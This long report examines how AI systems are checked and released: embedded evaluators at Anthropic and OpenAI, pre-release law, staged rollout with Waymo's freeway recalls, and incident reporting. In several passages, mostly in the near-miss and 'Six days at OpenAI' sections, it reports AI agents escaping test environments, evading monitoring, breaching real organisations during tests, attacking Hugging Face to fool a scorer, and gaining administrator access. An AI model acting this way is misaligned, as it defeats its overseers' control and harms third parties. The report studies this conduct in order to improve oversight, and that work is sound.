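Until recently, outside testers typically received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testers who see only the model also cannot check whether the company's monitors cover everywhere it runs.

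On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team of six METR evaluators access similar to that of its own employees, including company equipment and internal tools. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish all the evidence behind its safety decisions, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto the findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that Anthropic also decides what belongs in those categories.

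OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Details of the terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
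|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or the assessors can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers one run |
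| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", the level that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge.

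### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Faster research could make accidents more likely, because new models would arrive sooner and testers would have less time with each. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speed-up at less than twofold.

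*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of the report, which METR could read, differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

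In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out the uncertainty. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true value is above two.

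METR also looked at newer data, and most of its team judged that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or three would not have surprised them. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

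Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, broadly accepted METR's conclusions but declined to hand over the full report. White conceded that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

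### What the law requires before release

Some AI products need official permission before they go on sale. A medical device, for example, may need clearance from the FDA. The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York require no such permission for a general-purpose model. GovAI notes that all three laws build on the companies' voluntary frameworks.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties before release | Applies |
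|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Test the model, including with attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Systems for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring | Manage risks, test against limits set in advance, document the system and check that it meets the rules | From December 2, 2027 |
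| EU AI Act, regulated products | AI safety components in products such as lifts | The same | From August 2, 2028 |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and, by the time of release, a report on the model with a summary of the risk assessment | Since January 2026 |
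| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | From January 1, 2027 |

Most duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, the National Law Review reported that month. A company that sells software for screening job applicants now has another year before it must show that it has assessed the risks. Even then, developers can carry out the final check themselves for most of the listed uses, and they judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

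California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which used to be only promises. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just large enough to face the stricter duties. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

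### Judging one's own product

The company that profits from a release usually chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether they are good enough. This can cause accidents even when everyone is honest, because if the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for GPT-4o, the people deciding may favor the interpretation that lets them launch.

Embedded assessors may not be independent enough to correct this. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic has compared embedded assessors to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have government authority and the bank cannot dismiss them.

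The argument for self-assessment is that developers know their systems best and can run tests that outsiders can't afford. An inspector without that knowledge might approve a dangerous model or block a safe one. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, said reviewers need the right expertise and repeatable methods as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Companies also lose customers and face lawsuits when their products cause harm, although this is a weak deterrent if most of the harm falls on people who never bought the product.

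METR's work at Anthropic offers some support to both sides. METR published an unwelcome conclusion and Anthropic broadly accepted it, which would be odd if the arrangement were only for show. But METR published it twelve weeks after the risk report, and depended on Anthropic for the evidence and permission to publish.

The case for letting developers assess their own systems is much stronger for testing than for the final decision on release. A developer has to run most of the tests because nobody else has the same access or computing power, but someone with no stake in the launch could set the limit beforehand and judge the results. Governments could give assessors that role, along with public funding and a right of access that companies cannot withdraw. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators.

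## How does gradual release limit the damage?

Every release leaves some faults for users to find. The harm a fault does depends on how often it causes a failure, how many people use the system, and how long the developer takes to notice the fault and withdraw the system. In a staged release, the developer limits use at first, when it knows least about the system.

### Failure rate times use

The number of failures before a fault is gone is roughly

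failures = failure rate × uses per day × days until withdrawal

Suppose an update to a chatbot contains a fault that produces a harmful answer in one of 10,000 uses, and people use the chatbot 10 million times a day. The developer recognises the fault after 20 reports and then needs a day to withdraw the update. If everybody gets the update at once, it fails 1,000 times a day. The 20 reports arrive within half an hour, and another 1,000 failures happen while the developer withdraws the update, for a total of about 1,020. If only 1% of users get the update, it fails ten times a day. The 20 reports take two days to arrive, and ten more failures happen during the withdrawal, for a total of about 30.

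The small release avoids 990 failures, all of them during the day the developer takes to react. It avoids none of the first 20, because somebody has to experience those before the developer learns of the fault. A faster reaction can therefore prevent almost as many failures as a smaller release. If the developer could withdraw the update within an hour of learning of the fault, even a full release would cause about 62 failures.

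The example assumes that users report every failure, that the harm is visible at once, and that failures are spread evenly over users and days. The results change a lot when the first two assumptions are wrong:

| Situation | Failures with full release | Failures starting with 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Users report every failure at once | 1,020 | 30 |
| Users report one failure in 20 | 1,400 | 410 |
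| Harm shows after 60 days; everybody gets the update after 14 | about 61,000 | about 49,000 |

In the second row, the developer needs 400 failures to get its 20 reports. With 1% of users, that takes 40 days, and few companies would wait that long before widening the release. In the third row, the harm appears late, as with a missed cancer. By the time the first reports arrive, everybody has been using the update for more than six weeks, so starting small has prevented only a fifth of the failures.

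A small group can also miss rare failures. A fault that causes one failure in 10 million uses might show up about once a day after a full release, but only once in 100 days among 1% of users. A two-week trial with that 1% would have a 13% chance of revealing it. By the rule of three, two weeks without a failure in that group could still be followed by up to 21 failures a day once everybody has the update. If the developer expands to 10% of users next, the limit for that stage is about two a day, so several moderate steps are safer than going straight from a very small group to everybody.

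Nor can a small group reveal failures that need a whole fleet, such as a city blocked by stalled robotaxis.

Thirty failures may also be far too many if each one kills somebody. And a developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. OpenAI tried to reduce this risk in 2019 by publishing its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it watched for misuse. That gave some warning about the larger versions, but OpenAI could not withdraw any size it had already published. A developer can learn more by offering the model on its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights.

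### Ways to start small

The most cautious form of gradual release is shadow deployment, in which the new system runs silently beside the old one. A hospital could feed its patients' data to a new sepsis alert for three months without showing the alerts to staff, then check them against the patients who actually developed sepsis. A wrong alert harms nobody, and the hospital has time to discover problems that develop slowly. But it won't learn whether nurses would ignore the alerts, or trust them and watch patients less closely. Driving software tested this way has the same limitation, because other drivers can't react to its choices.

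A company can give the system to a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. A random 1% of users is best for estimating the failure rate. Employees and volunteers are more convenient, but they differ from typical users. For example, a company that tries a chatbot on its own engineers will learn little about how it answers a lonely 14-year-old.

Under restricted access, the developer lets only chosen users, such as hospitals or security firms, use the system. These users can check the output, and a contract can require them to report faults. Their skill prevents some accidents, but it also keeps the developer from seeing the mistakes that less expert users would make.

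The last option is to limit what the system does. A bank might let a chatbot answer questions about opening hours for a month before allowing it to move money. The operational design domain sets limits of this kind for driverless cars.

California requires manufacturers of autonomous vehicles to test first with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy their vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, but only six have received one to test without a driver.

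The required mileage can rule out only very bad systems. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A system with ten times that rate would have a 15% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

### Making each failure cheaper

Total harm also depends on how much damage each failure does. Narrow permissions and separate backups, like those the dental company adopted, reduce that damage even when the failure rate stays the same.

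Developers can also make actions reversible. An email agent can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and a file agent can move files to a recycling folder instead of erasing them. When an action can't be undone, limiting its size or speed reduces the damage. The programming agent that deleted about 55,500 files in under two minutes would have deleted fewer than 200 in that time if its user had capped it at 100 a minute.

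Rollback, the return to the previous version, shortens the reaction time in the formula. The developer has to keep the old version ready, with enough computers to run it, and have a switch that moves users back without a new installation. Deciding beforehand what would trigger a rollback, such as a doubling of complaints, helps avoid arguments during an emergency. OpenAI needed about a day to roll back its flattering GPT-4o update. A developer with a system that switches back automatically when an error rate jumps may need only minutes.

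Rollback restores the old software but doesn't undo what the new version has already done, such as sending emails. The new version may also have saved data in a format that the old one cannot read, so careful engineers change the format in a separate release, in a way that both versions can handle. Rollback also brings back the old version's faults, which may include the security hole that the update was meant to close.

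### Waymo's expansion

Waymo has expanded its driverless taxi service by city, type of passenger and type of road. Its public service started in Phoenix in 2020 and reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Los Angeles, about 300,000 people joined a waiting list before Waymo opened the service to anyone with the app, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.

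Waymo added freeways later. Employees and their guests took freeway rides for more than a year, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. In November 2025, the company opened freeways to "a growing number of public riders" around San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). California regulators have a say in such steps. In August 2026, the state's Public Utilities Commission approved a larger service area and a new type of vehicle, more than six months after Waymo applied, according to a letter from CPUC (2026).

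Waymo bases its figure of 82% fewer injury crashes on a rate of 0.67 per million driverless miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven by the end of June 2026, they had about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The human rate corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

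IIHS did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes. It used Waymo's mileage figures, but its researchers decided for themselves which crashes a human driver would have reported. Results for all reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

This is some of the best evidence on the safety of any deployed AI system, but it has gaps. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the cars have driven too few freeway miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also objects that it pools many software versions (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo replies that it assesses each new version separately before release, and that splitting the miles by version would make the statistics less certain. Waymo also says it has too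 few miles to judge fatal crashes on their own.

Waymo's safety record is what one would hope to see from a gradual release. It doesn't prove that the gradual release made the cars safer, because nobody knows how they would have done if Waymo had expanded faster.

### The freeway recalls

Waymo had more trouble on freeways. The dates below come mainly from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

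| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19, 2026 | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June 16–29 | Waymo updates the software on the 3,871 cars in the recall |
| June 25 | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
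| October 1–November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| November 9 | Three more |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo later pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| November 19 | Waymo files a second freeway recall, which covers 4,488 cars and has no permanent fix yet |

One passenger in May described a Waymo that drove through cones and swerved around trucks, leaving the rider feeling "utterly helpless" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). Waymo says the closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall caused no collisions or injuries.

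Limited operating conditions made the response much easier. Waymo owns every car, so it could restrict freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents, whereas an ordinary carmaker would have had to contact thousands of owners. In November, the rest of the service continued, with more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that only some of the 15 metropolitan areas where Waymo runs driverless rides had freeway service to begin with.

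The earlier stages were less successful at finding the fault, which reached the public despite more than a year of rides with employees and guests. Those rides may have passed through too few construction zones to reveal the problem. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Weeks later, cars in another region got into the same kind of danger in a different way. The June software was meant to improve their recognition of construction zones in general, but it was not enough to prevent this.

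Waymo could easily have mistaken luck for a successful repair. There were eight incidents in the 37 days up to November 6, or one every four or five days. At that rate, if incidents happened independently, more than one week in five would pass without any. But they tend to cluster, because one badly marked closure can mislead several cars in a night, and clustering makes quiet periods even longer.

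It is also unclear whether Waymo's repair for school buses worked. A software version the company released on August 20, 2025 could let its cars drive past a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo's monitoring detected one such event on September 22, and the company released a corrected version on November 5, eleven weeks after the faulty one. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

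In the formula, then, the days until withdrawal should run until the fault is gone, which may be long after the developer announces a repair. Keeping the system out of the dangerous setting is more reliable, since a car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a freeway construction zone. Similarly, when Waymo found in May 2026 that its cars might drive onto flooded roads, it first tightened the weather limits on their operation and updated their maps, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

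### Learning by release

Some developers argue that society can learn to live safely with AI only by using it. OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. No laboratory can reproduce millions of users, and some effects, such as students handing in essays they didn't write, appear only once people change their habits. Some people therefore have to use a system before its effects are fully known. It is better to start by releasing a weak system to a few people than a powerful one to everyone, and releasing stronger systems gradually gives schools, courts and regulators time to adapt.

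Waiting can also lead to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that compared releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people with holding them back for years until they are much safer, and found that early release prevented more harm. In a city where human drivers had 1,000 injury crashes a year, replacing all of them today with cars that are 10% safer would prevent 100 of those crashes a year, so waiting ten years for something better would mean 1,000 extra injury crashes. This reasoning assumes that early release doesn't slow later progress. A terrible accident that led to a long ban could reverse the result.

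The objection to gradual release is that it makes the public the test group. People in a medical trial agree to take part, an ethics board reviews the plan, and an independent committee can often stop the trial. A construction worker behind a row of cones on Route 101 hasn't agreed to be part of a test. The Teamsters union makes a related complaint in a lawsuit against California's new rules for testing self-driving heavy trucks, arguing that a decision with "life-and-death consequences" must involve public input (Teamsters, 2026). The complaint may be valid even though the union also has drivers' jobs to protect.

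Exposing people to a risk to learn from it is also harder to defend if nobody collects the results. IIHS points out that companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion.

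The argument for learning by release is strongest for systems like driverless city taxis, because crashes are visible, each one hurts few people, and the results can be compared with human drivers' safety record. The argument is much weaker for a system whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe, or whose harm takes years to appear. Even for taxis, the developer should say in advance what result would stop the expansion. Otherwise the release may just continue more slowly, whatever the results.

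### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that applies to any new technology. Early on, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge used the example of the car, whose worst problem, as identified by an early British inquiry, was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time the deaths, smog and traffic jams became obvious, whole cities depended on driving.

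Gradual release can ease the dilemma, because people learn about some of a technology's effects while it is still easy to change. A few thousand robotaxis can be ordered off the freeway overnight, and their passengers take a slower road. If robotaxis had replaced most private cars, the same order could leave a city's workers unable to get to work. But developers mostly learn from a small release about failures that happen to individual users. They can't learn from it what happens when everyone relies on the technology and the alternatives are gone.

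People can also come to depend on a system faster than evidence about it accumulates. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, then little more than a year old, from ChatGPT. So many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and preferred technologies that are cheap to correct when they go wrong. For AI, that partly means keeping an alternative ready to use. For example, a hospital that uses software to read scans can have its radiologists read some of them unaided every week. This costs money and looks wasteful while the software works, but it lets the hospital switch the software off as soon as it finds a fault.

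## How can users and the public anticipate failures?

A hospital can switch off faulty software only if somebody there knows about the fault. People outside an AI company can learn about faults by reading what developers, regulators and researchers publish, and by trying a system on their own cases before relying on it. They cannot run most of the tests described so far, and they rarely hear how a system failed for other customers.

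### What outsiders can read

| Source | What a reader can learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Test results and known faults at release | Products that other companies build on the model |
| Recall notices | A specific fault, the products affected and the remedy | Faults nobody has found, and repairs the maker doesn't call a recall |
| Crash reports | How individual automated vehicles crashed | Miles driven, and details the company marks as confidential |
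| Incident databases | Examples of failure from many industries | Events that never became public, and the number of uses |
| Independent tests | How competing products compare | Unreleased models and most real conversations |

Numbers in a system card can mislead a reader who doesn't know how the developer ran the test. Mills (2026) gives an example in the Axios article *Scoop*, taken from the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of the runs where escaping was the only way to complete its task, so the figure does not show how often it would try this in an office.

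Recall data can also miss failures. The study of 950 AI medical devices that found many early recalls did not count software updates unless they were labelled as recalls, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. If a maker repairs a fault in a routine update, the fault may therefore not appear in the figures.

Incident databases are limited by what is disclosed. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records how Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. An AI wrote the summary, and the OECD warns that the record does not represent its official views. The public knows about these incidents because Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced what it had found, according to *Anthropic says its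 AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). Without that review, the incidents might never have been recorded.

Independent tests are the most useful source for someone choosing between products. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes a study in which Transluce had chatbots talk to 690,853 simulated users in distress. GPT-4o encouraged users' delusions in 82% of conversations, compared with about 6% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 36% for Grok 4.5, a current model at the time. The simulated users may differ from real ones, but the sixfold difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 is large enough to matter to a worried parent.

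### Who has to report what

Several laws require companies to tell a government about serious incidents. This is how the main duties stand in December 2026:

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
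| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, usually the developers | Serious incidents | The authority of the country where the incident happened, or in some cases the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
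| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| US automated vehicles | Manufacturers and operators | Crashes | NHTSA | 5 days if serious; monthly for lesser crashes of driverless systems |
| US medical devices | Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
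| US medical devices | Hospitals and similar facilities | Deaths and serious injuries | The manufacturer, and for deaths also the FDA | 10 working days |

The most important duty to report serious AI incidents in Europe today is the one covering general-purpose models. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Filing a report doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this principle has not yet been proven in practice.

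It is less clear whether anyone has to report failures of high-risk systems yet. The EU has postponed most of the rules for these systems until at least December 2027, but Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the reporting duty for AI in regulated products as applicable since August 2, 2026. If the rules that make a system "high-risk" do not apply yet, it is hard to see who would have to report, so there will probably be few reports before the end of 2027.

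Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the reporting duty, which is fairly demanding. A provider may send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause of the incident. If one company developed both the model and the system built on it, the report usually goes to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

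Under most of these laws, the reporting period starts when the company learns of the incident. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so a 72-hour limit would have expired ten days after the break-in ended. A company that monitors its systems badly can therefore report later than a careful one without breaking the law.

The definitions also exclude many incidents. California's law mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophes and cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so it's doubtful whether the law required a report. According to Platformer, OpenAI published details that it did not have to. California keeps individual reports confidential, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous yearly summaries. Members of the public can also send reports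 to the office.

The American rules for medical devices go further in one way, by requiring manufacturers to report some near misses. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause a death or serious injury.

### Learning from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots received no warning.

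The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and sends out alerts. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. The system has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to measure how often something goes wrong, but even a single good report may reveal a hazard.

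AI has no equivalent, although AI companies have many near misses they could share. Mills reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of events in which models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had got around safeguards, escaped test environments, set up message boards or tried to avoid monitoring. Some of the events happened in real use. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, and news had emerged of a breach of an Australian government website.

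The total may be less alarming than it sounds. It comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts and some behaviour that testers provoked on purpose. Most of the events are not known to have harmed anybody. The companies also run their models hundreds of thousands of times or more in tests, and odd behaviour in 5% of 400,000 runs would produce 20,000 events. Still, even if only one in 100 of the events under review were a true near miss, the companies would know of hundreds of near misses that outsiders had never heard about.

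Sharing warnings of failures would help AI companies too. If ten developers each see the same strange failure once a year, each can dismiss it as a fluke, but a shared reporting system would receive ten similar reports. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national database, makes this argument in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary hub, probably run by the standards agency NIST, that would keep reports confidential. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not.

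Copying aviation's system for reporting mistakes would not be simple. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears losing a licence, and the regulator can remove that fear. An AI company fears lawsuits, bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets, and a regulator's promise not to fine it would remove none of those fears. However, AI agents leave written records of nearly everything they do, so a company could search for near misses without waiting for anyone to report them.

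### Six days at OpenAI

An incident report usually contains what the company believes happened. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also let outsiders look at the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators could and could not do. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of its computing for free.

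Wijk and two colleagues first spent two days at OpenAI at the end of July. They had about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Records picked this way are useful for studying the intrusion, but they can miss agents that used the message board without joining in. The three noted the gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit, in mid-August, they finally received a set covering nearly all the agents on the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 records.

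OpenAI also chose the period the investigators would cover, June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. They therefore did not examine the agents' first escape in May or anything that happened after July 13. Platformer, citing OpenAI's own report, says agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters after that date, and the public has to rely on OpenAI to learn how that ended.

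Another problem was that many records ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers. They made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied to them, though they saw no sign of it.

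OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the final report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they mention in the text. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their choices in drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

METR had published a list of what a thorough investigation would need, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The comparison shows how far this one fell short:

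| What METR asks for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attackers |
| Complete records of the incident | Nearly complete for one week, on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, since the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

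METR also wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. It accepts that these investigations could take weeks or months, and suggests a shorter inquiry first to establish the basic facts.

Even with these limits, the visit showed that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to fool the scorer, not to steal the test answers as was commonly believed. A company worried about stolen answers would secure them better, but that would have done little to stop these agents.

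### The case for official investigators

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body that could investigate AI incidents without an invitation. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their proposal, which is modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, can demand documents and testimony, and requires airlines to preserve the wreckage. The new body could open an inquiry only after clearly defined events, and would have to limit it to the incident in question and protect confidential information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has also called for an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents.

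An investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has shown how much an accident investigation body can find out about an AI accident. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver's phone was streaming a television programme at the time. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) used 48 documents, including the NTSB's, to trace the causes beyond the driver.

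The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost the history it needed to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard if it could no longer avoid a crash. Police calculated that she needed to walk another 2.1 feet to get clear.

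Uber's practices also contributed to the crash. The company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, with no system to check that the remaining driver was watching the road. It had no safety manager for its test operations, and staff who saw a danger could not halt the tests. Someone with access could have discovered all of this before the crash. An incident database that recorded only that a car hit a pedestrian, and not these causes, would have taught other developers very little.

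The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow. The NTSB took about 20 months to complete its work on the Uber crash, and in that time an AI company might replace the model under investigation several times. A new agency would also have to compete with AI companies for people who understand their systems. METR's idea of a short first inquiry followed by a longer one would help with the delay. Hiring outside experts, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, would also help.

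Bills in Congress deal mostly with reporting. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would have developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The FRONTIER Act would require reports of critical safety incidents and create a senior AI security post in the same department, CFO Dive reports.

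### Four questions for a small clinic

Most people choosing an AI system have no investigation of it to read. Suppose a clinic with two doctors and 200 consultations a week is considering an AI note-taker, a program that listens to each consultation and drafts the note for the patient's file. Suppliers in the United States generally sell these programs as office software, not as medical devices, so the FDA's recall records are unlikely to help. The clinic can still learn a good deal by asking four questions.

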